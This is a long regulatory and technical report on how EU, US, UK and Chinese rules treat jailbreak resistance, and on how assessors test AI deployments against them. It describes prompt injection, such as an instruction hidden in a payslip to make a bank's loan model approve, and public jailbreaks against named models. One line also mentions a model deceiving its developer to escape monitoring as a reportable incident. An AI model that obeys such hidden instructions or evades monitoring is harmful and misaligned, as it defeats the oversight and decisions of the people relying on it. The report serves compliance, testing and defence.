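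| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate and child abuse imagery | Providers and deployers | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
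| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may take part | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly large ones | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, mainly large ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Online services with certain features | In force |
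| China's GB/T 45654 | Generative AI services offered to the public | In effect since November 2025, as a recommended standard |

### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act places most duties on "providers". Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Under Article 3, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

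If the hardware shop builds an assistant on a rented model and launches it under its own name, the shop is the provider of that system, and the model's developer is the provider of the model. If the shop uses a finished chatbot from a software company, it is only a deployer. Someone who jailbreaks the assistant at home for fun is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act doesn't regulate them, though criminal law may.

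Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals can take far less, so a company could remove the safeguards without taking on a model provider's duties.

### The largest general-purpose models in the EU

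Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and releasing the weights doesn't exempt it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing meant to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must keep the model secure as well, a duty that mainly concerns theft of the weights. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, default settings or a period for keeping users' conversations.

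Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to make their safety measures strong enough to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and to assess how easily people could get around those measures. In most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. They send the AI Office a report on each new model and keep the supporting documents for ten years. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, which removes some of the legal risk that discourages researchers from reporting jailbreaks.

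Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that following such a code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

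The July amendment gave the AI Office further powers over finished products. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as a developer's chatbot. It can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that doesn't cooperate. It can also order a company to keep data relevant to an investigation, which could conflict with a promise of zero retention. Customers who depend on that promise should check how their contract deals with legal orders.

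### An EU ban that depends on safeguards

The EU rule that comes closest to requiring jailbreak resistance has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic, nonconsensual intimate images of identifiable people, the kind of harm in the Grok episode.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent such images, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or others report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

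The European Union's explanatory text for the amendment lists measures that could qualify as safeguards, including cleaning training data, refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Under the text, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must account for foreseeable ways to bypass the measures that don't require significant technical modification.

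A jailbreak that uses only words requires no technical modification. Once one is public, a provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen its use. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is more likely to count as significant modification. Under the explanatory text, open-source release is taken into account in deciding which corrections are reasonable. The text sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The Act's highest fines apply, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

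The ban also affects testing, since successful red-teaming may create illegal images. For child abuse material, the amendment makes an exception where national law provides a defence, which can include red-teaming to check compliance. Testers should therefore confirm that their country provides this defence before they start.

### High-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail.

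Article 15 clearly covers prompt injection, such as instructions that a job candidate hides in a CV, because an outsider is changing the system's output. Whether it covers jailbreaks is less clear, because the attacker is often an authorised user of the system.

None of this applies yet. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Without them, providers would have had to work out for themselves what "appropriate" meant.

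The delay also gives providers a reason to put off major redesigns, even ones that would improve security. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until a significant design change triggers them in full, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 12 of the Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially those on personal data, provide otherwise. Many AI services keep conversations for much less time, so a recruiter that relies on its supplier's records may need to start keeping its own.

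*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. One difficulty is that Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity in the same sentence, even though the article treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity issue.

### The US executive order and Congress

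No US federal statute sets a general standard for jailbreak resistance. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

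The order requires agencies to improve their own cyber defences and set up a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. It doesn't require developers to test safeguards, choose particular defaults, keep logs or report incidents. The designation depends on what a model can do, so better classifiers might not take it off the list.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes how much official machinery it creates. The order's section on frontier models can't be used to create mandatory licensing. But the order doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used export controls to halt access to Fable 5. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, but it loses an early chance to find out what worries officials.

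Federal law could still displace state rules. Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan discussion draft published in June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In October, Congress was still considering rival proposals. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that one of them, a draft from Anthropic, would have overridden some state laws, but that the company promised to rewrite that wording. A draft bill has no legal force, and an executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers must still follow state laws.

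### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws have the same requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

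The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, engaging in serious criminal conduct or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, which resembles the idea of uplift.

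A large developer must publish how it assesses these risks, reduces them, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside testing. If it removes sensitive details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't specify a jailbreak test, default settings or how long to keep conversations.

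New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer commits a violation if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that promises in its framework to run a certain red-team test before every release would have a legal reason to run it, but the same rule gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Smaller developers of frontier models have some duties too, but the main penalties apply only to large ones.

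### When a jailbreak becomes a reportable incident

Under these laws, developers usually have to report harm, but rarely a jailbreak alone. In New York, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. A developer doesn't have to report a universal jailbreak for biological weapons if a researcher finds it and nobody uses it.

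Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have no similar duty to report a jailbreak, even one that exposes the same dangerous abilities.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
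| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's law. In both states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the reporting period can begin before the developer has confirmed an incident, as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened. New York may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a company might eventually need only one procedure.

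These narrow definitions spare regulators thousands of reports about minor jailbreaks, but under them a regulator may not hear of a serious weakness until someone has exploited it. A duty to report confirmed universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous areas would alert regulators earlier without adding many reports, provided the law defined "universal".

### Companion chatbots, children and the FTC

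California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

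These rules are among the few that directly set a default. They don't require jailbreak tests, and their protections for minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas New York's RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue. A separate New York law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

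The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and can act against unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies without an AI-specific law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. In 2026 CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking at safeguards more broadly and seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

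A subpoena doesn't show that a company broke the law. But if a company advertises strong protection while its own tests show that simple jailbreaks work, the FTC could argue that it misled customers. Before quoting a jailbreak test result, marketing staff should therefore know which version of the system the test covered and what counted as a success.

### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

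The UK's Online Safety Act regulates services according to what they let people do. In a November 2024 open letter, the regulator Ofcom explained how the Act covers chatbots. The Act applies if users can share a chatbot's output with each other or create chatbots for others to use. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service, and one that can generate pornography needs strong age checks.

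Services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce it and keep written records of the assessment. Services that children are likely to use have further duties to protect them. An operator that knows people can easily jailbreak its chatbot into producing illegal content should include that in its risk assessment. The Act doesn't set a minimum refusal rate or require operators to log every conversation. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

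This approach left a gap for chatbots that talk to one person at a time, don't search the web and can't produce pornography. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. Operators who relied on the gap should check the Act's current scope before assuming they are exempt.

### China's numerical tests

*Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654), published in 2025 by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical criteria, while most other rules are qualitative. It covers generative AI services offered to the public, especially those that could influence public opinion. Under the standard, providers build sets of test questions, update them at least monthly and draw random samples from them.

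| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Generated content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Generated content, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |

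The code GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the numbers aren't law in themselves. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, and the refusal figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". But the standard supports the official registration and testing of AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also describes an earlier draft as supporting China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI. A provider that missed the figures would probably have to explain why.

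The questions to refuse must cover 17 risks in two groups. One group includes subversion of state power, terrorism, violence and pornography, and the other covers types of discrimination. Weapons of mass destruction have no category of their own. The questions to answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a service can't pass by refusing everything politically sensitive. A high score therefore indicates compliance with Chinese content rules as well as safety in the sense Western developers usually mean.

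The standard also requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks, and to reassess safety after important updates. They must announce rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. If a service is suitable for children, guardians must be able to limit its use. Models that run on a user's own device must keep safety logs. The main text sets no minimum period for keeping logs and no deadline for reporting incidents to the authorities.

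### Fixed thresholds or "appropriate" protection

With a fixed threshold, a small company knows what it has to achieve, and an official can check the result without deciding what "appropriate" means. China's version also sets a numerical limit on over-refusal, so a developer can't pass by blocking everything. None of the American or European rules described here sets a numerical limit of this kind.

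A service can pass China's refusal test and still be easy to jailbreak, because the test doesn't require any of its questions to be disguised by a jailbreak. DeepSeek helped draft the standard that sets the test, yet a public jailbreak worked on its V4-Pro model in FAR.AI's tests. The model refused every direct request in those tests, which used different questions from China's.

A service can also pass overall while failing badly on one risk. A sample of 300 questions spread evenly over 17 risks contains about 18 on each. The pass mark allows 15 failures, so a service could answer 15 of the 18 questions about terrorism and still pass if it refused everything else. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require larger samples.

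Chance also affects the score. A service that would refuse 93% of all such questions has about a 10% chance of refusing at least 95% of a random 300. If its provider tested five independent samples and reported only the best result, the chance of reporting at least 95% would rise to about 42%. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model before testing it again. A provider that used the same questions to improve and retest the model could raise its score without making the service much safer.

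Using a single number also means counting minor and severe harms equally, as an unweighted attack success rate does. Lawmakers could set a stricter figure for weapons, but attacks improve, and a demanding figure may be easy to meet a year later.

A duty to provide "appropriate" protection can adapt to the harm and to new attacks without a change in the law, but companies may not learn what it requires until a regulator penalises one of them. Large developers can pay lawyers and testers to reduce that uncertainty, while a small deployer may block too many requests or accept the risk of a penalty. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate, but a company would still have to turn them into thresholds for its own product.

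A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting minimum scores for direct requests and known jailbreaks, separately for each serious harm, along with a limit on how often systems refuse harmless questions. For adaptive attacks, it could require developers to disclose who tested the system, what access the testers had and how long they took to succeed. The regulator would need to choose the test questions itself, keep them secret and replace them regularly, which takes more technical staff than enforcing a score that companies measure themselves.

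## Checking a deployment against those expectations

Before measuring whether a product's protection is "appropriate", an assessor has to turn the law's wording into a claim about that product that a test could prove false. The assessor may work for the company or for an outside firm.

The assessor starts by quoting the key words of the duty, so that nobody can later argue from a looser paraphrase. The assessor then writes a specific claim, decides what to measure, chooses a test and sets a pass mark. The pass mark and the reason for it should be written down before the test. Finally, the assessor lists the evidence and records whatever the test leaves unchecked.

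### A developer releasing a general-purpose model

In this invented case, a developer is releasing a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. The wording on adversarial testing and delay comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. The rest comes from the Code, whose text the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

| Area and key words | Claim | Measure and test | Pass mark and reason | Evidence | Gap |
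|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults: "other software into which the model may be integrated" | Every service offering the model runs the tested safeguards by default | Share of 50 forbidden requests blocked on each service, from a new account | All 50 on every service, because attackers can choose the weakest | Settings and results for each service | Partner clouds may update later |
| Red-teaming: "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" | Experts can't find a universal biology jailbreak within 200 hours | Hours until first success by outside testers who adapt their attacks | No success in 200 hours, four times as long as monitoring takes to detect persistent attackers | Test plan, versions, every attempt, hours per tester | Covers only biology and only English |
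| Classifiers: "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Classifiers stop known jailbreaks and rarely block ordinary work | Misses among 300 disguised requests per domain; refusals among 100,000 ordinary requests | No misses, which supports a true rate below about 1%; at most 100 refusals, the loss the developer has agreed to accept | Test sets, thresholds, graded answers | Shows little about new attacks |
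| Logs: "keep track of and document relevant information before serious incidents occur" | Investigators can reconstruct an attack spread over several accounts | Number of 20 staged attacks that staff reconstruct | All 20, because staff know when each attack took place | Log extracts and investigators' reports | Customers with zero retention |
| Incident response: "without undue delay" | The developer can confirm an incident and report it within two days | Time taken in an unannounced weekend drill | 48 hours, the Code's shortest deadline | Timed record and draft report | Deployers may be slow to pass on incidents |

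The reasons matter more than the numbers, which another developer might set differently. For instance, if monitoring took 150 hours to detect a persistent attacker, 200 hours of resistance would leave little margin.

### A bank using a hosted model for credit decisions

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to build a tool that reads loan applications and recommends whether to lend. The bank puts the tool into service under its own name, so it is the provider of a high-risk system, though not of the model. Its duties begin in December 2027, but it wants to find any problems before then.

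Prompt injection is a more obvious threat to the bank than weapons jailbreaks, which matter little here. An applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip telling the model to approve the loan. The bank would learn almost nothing about that threat from the developer's results on biological weapons. The key words on logs come from Article 12 of the AI Act and the rest from Article 15, as published by the European Commission.

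| Area and key words | Claim | Measure and test | Pass mark and reason | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults: "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" | The tool always uses the model, prompt and filters that the bank approved | Differences found by a daily automatic check, plus a test prompt for each filter | No unapproved differences, because software can compare settings exactly | The model may change while its name stays the same |
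| Red-teaming: "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" | Hidden instructions don't turn a refusal into an approval | Changed results when testers add hidden text to 300 applications that the tool consistently refuses | No changes, which supports a true rate below about 1%; a loan officer also checks each approval | A skilled attacker could refine an attack for weeks |
| Classifiers: "prevent, detect, respond to" | The input filter finds hidden instructions and rarely stops honest applicants | Share found in 300 altered documents; share flagged among 2,000 past applications | At least 292 found, to support a true rate of 95%; at most 20 flagged, as many as staff can review in a week | Few test documents in some languages |
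| Logs: "automatic recording of events" | Staff can reconstruct any recommendation from the past six months | Number of 50 random recommendations that a colleague from another team can reconstruct | All 50, because the bank has to keep these logs for at least six months | The developer deletes its own records after 30 days |
| Incident response: "respond to, resolve and control for attacks" | The bank can stop the tool and process applications by hand | Time taken in an unannounced drill | One hour, because staff can recheck an hour's decisions within a day | The bank may not hear of a new jailbreak promptly |

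A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the red-teaming test uses applications that the tool refuses every time. With borderline applications, the bank couldn't tell whether the hidden text or chance had changed the result.

The bank can test its own tool from end to end, but it can't inspect the model or the developer's safeguards.

| Area | Evidence the bank can produce | Evidence it needs from the developer |
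|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Settings, system prompt and results of the daily check | Exact model version, fixed safeguards and notice of changes |
| Red-teaming | Results on its own application documents | Results for this model and service, with the testers' access and hours |
| Classifiers | Detection and false-positive rates, including separate rates for groups of applicants | What the developer's classifiers should block, their error rates and the languages they cover |
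| Logs | Applications, recommendations, settings and staff decisions | Classifier scores and versions, retention periods and who can read the data |
| Incident response | Drill records and a manual fallback procedure | A commitment to warn customers, and how long past fixes took |

The AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but the bank may want more than the law guarantees. It has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. If the developer won't supply important information, the bank should record the gap instead of copying a marketing claim into its file. It could then choose another supplier or give the tool less influence over lending decisions.

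### Sampling error

The bank's pass mark of 292 is stricter than the claimed 95% because a sample can make a system look better or worse than it is.

The Chinese standard's refusal test illustrates the problem. With the minimum sample of 300 questions, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China allow 15 failures, or 5%. A service that would truly refuse 94% of such questions should fail the test. Its chance of passing is the chance of 15 or fewer failures when each question has a 6% chance of failure:

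P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to 15

This comes to about 28%. Similar calculations give the chances for other services.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

These figures assume a very large question bank. The standard allows a bank of only 500 questions, and a sample of 300 would cover most of it. If the service would refuse exactly 470 of the 500, its chance of passing falls to about 17%. But the result describes only those 500 questions, which may differ from what users ask.

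An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95% needs 292 refusals out of 300. But a service that truly refuses 97% would miss this stricter mark more than half the time. Only a larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. With 3,000 questions and the original 95% pass mark, the 94% service would pass only about 1% of the time. The bank might therefore want to test its filter on more than 300 documents.

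### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A developer can use a safety case to argue from results like these that the remaining risk is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. If it is, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent the misuse.

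*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the model adds no more than a set amount of risk. Smaller claims support it, for example, that the test requests resemble a real attacker's and that the testers are more skilled than the novices the developer is worried about. Each smaller claim needs evidence, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the whole case.

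The testers record how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. When a tester would have been banned, the developer doesn't close the account but adds the time that a real attacker would need to get a new one. A separate team measures that time. The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes extra time E(r), then:

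p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

For example, suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and makes ten a day. This takes 20 days without safeguards, or 80 if evading the safeguards adds 60 days. Suppose also that there are ten attempts a year, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of success after getting all the answers and no chance before then. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.4 a year to 0.05. If 0.02 successes a year would have happened without any AI model, the protected model adds 0.03 a year.

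The result depends heavily on how long attackers would persist, which experts have to guess. If 10% would persist for 80 days, the model adds 0.08 successes a year, nearly three times as many. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and suggest choosing cautious values. They also warn that too much caution could cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

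The developer in the paper keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In the paper's example simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests, and the paper doesn't solve those cases.

A safety case has no special legal status in the EU. It can help a developer explain why its safeguards are adequate, but regulators don't have to accept the argument.

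### Recommendations and technical standards

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each biological risk and for false positives.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
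3. Assess each major way of deploying the model.
4. Specify how safeguards will become stronger as the model provides more uplift.
5. Explain how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
6. Create trusted access for vetted researchers.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions.

An assessor could use the list as questions for a developer, and most of it would also work for cybersecurity. The list is voluntary guidance and has not been formally peer reviewed. The report also includes a preliminary sketch of how to combine results into overall "safeguard levels".

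Formal standards are at different stages of completion. ISO/IEC 42001, final since 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its objectives, risk assessments and audits. It doesn't set a level of jailbreak resistance, so certification shows that a company has a process, not that its safeguards work. The European standards body ETSI published the final version of its AI security standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. The planned European standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI, prEN 18282, and the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, were still drafts in late 2025, so an assessor should check their status before citing them.

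The AI Act presumes that a company complies only where it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and has listed in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is final but not harmonised, so following it doesn't give a company that presumption.

MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark shows how test results can be used in a management system. Goel and colleagues suggest setting the largest acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before release. They also list records to keep for auditors, including the benchmark version, a log of prompts and answers, and minutes of the managers' meeting about the results. The minutes show whether a bad result led to any changes.

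### COMPL-AI and a bank's dashboard

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the AI Act into 18 technical requirements for language models and linked them to public benchmarks where possible. Current benchmarks can measure 12 of them. The Act's call for "appropriate traceability and explainability", for example, is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure explainability and the Act doesn't say how much is enough. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI isn't official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

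The French bank BNP Paribas has built a dashboard on top of COMPL-AI for staff who approve AI systems but don't write code. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes why the bank wanted one. When a reviewer asked what lay behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log to find the ten relevant answers. The dashboard, also called VERA, links each score to the tests and answers behind it, and each exported report identifies the run that produced it.

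The dashboard's summary score still needs careful reading. It combines cyber resilience (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). In a demonstration on four small open-weight models, every model scored 1.000 for robustness because the software had to use a simpler substitute test, and 0.728 for privacy because that test scanned a set of invented documents instead of the model. Those two parts contributed 34.6 points to each model's total, which ranged from 58.9 to 67.0, so more than half of every total came from scores that did not distinguish the models. VERA marks the substitute test in its detailed table, but someone who looked only at the total would miss it.

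Quériaux and colleagues also asked ten people to answer questions about test results. The participants got 42 of 60 answers right with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. But three of the ten correctly said how many benchmarks had been run when using the dashboard, compared with seven when using the files. This is worrying because an assessor has to know what the tests left out. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the study doesn't show whether compliance staff would benefit from the dashboard.

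Suites like this give the bank an easy first check, but they can't replace its tests on payslips and loan applications. They are even less suitable for the developer in the other case. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) argues that common benchmarks mostly test knowledge and performance, while the Code covers systemic risks that also depend on how a model behaves and where people use it.

### What the checks miss

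Most assessments test one configuration out of many. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts the system prompt, tools, safeguards and settings as part of the configuration, and notes that changing any of them can change the result. Even with a single system prompt, a model available through five services, with three access levels and reasoning either on or off, has 30 configurations. Running 300 questions on each would take 9,000 requests. An assessor can save effort by fully testing the configuration that looks weakest and running a short check on the others, but has to explain why that configuration looks weakest.

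Updates soon make test results out of date. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, so nobody could finish a long test before the system changed. An assessor can also check the update process and decide which changes require a new test. Signatories of the Code must run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, which could be based on time or on changes in who can use it. Under China's rule on reassessing after "important" updates, someone must also decide which updates count as important.

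Money can also influence an assessment, because a testing firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to choose an easy test or understate a failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring testers who own no shares in the developer and paying them large sums for getting past the safeguards, though the developer still chooses whom to hire. The biosecurity group SecureBio publishes some of its assessments independently of developers, which makes it harder for them to hide a bad result.

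Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so the assessment is affected by the same vagueness that the assessor is trying to remove from the duty. Under AEF-1, a standard written by a group of evaluators, SecureBio tests models as close to their released form as possible and also asks for versions without safety filters.

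Some checks examine only documents. Under the Chinese standard's reference method, an assessor checks whether a provider monitors for attacks by reading its monitoring plans and records, without trying an attack. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) offers a template for safety frameworks that links passages to the parts of the Code they address. A developer can use it to find a commitment it forgot to write about, but a complete framework can still describe a classifier that doesn't work. Documents are the right evidence for some duties, such as assigning responsibility for reporting incidents. For a claim about resistance, an assessor should ask for at least one test that the system could have failed.

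### Keeping details from attackers

Developers may reasonably reply that publishing all this evidence would help attackers. The classifier scores that helped government testers attack Anthropic's system would presumably help criminals too. Successful prompts, exact thresholds and lists of untested areas are also risky to publish.

That doesn't justify withholding everything. An attacker gains little from knowing how many experts tested a system, for how long, which version they used and what counted as success. FAR.AI publishes the estimated cost of jailbreaking each model without publishing working jailbreaks. A developer could publish that kind of information, give the sensitive details to regulators and let a trusted assessor examine them in confidence. The bank might see the assessor's findings about the bank's own service under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer only asserts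 that the safeguards are strong, the bank should treat the claim as untested.
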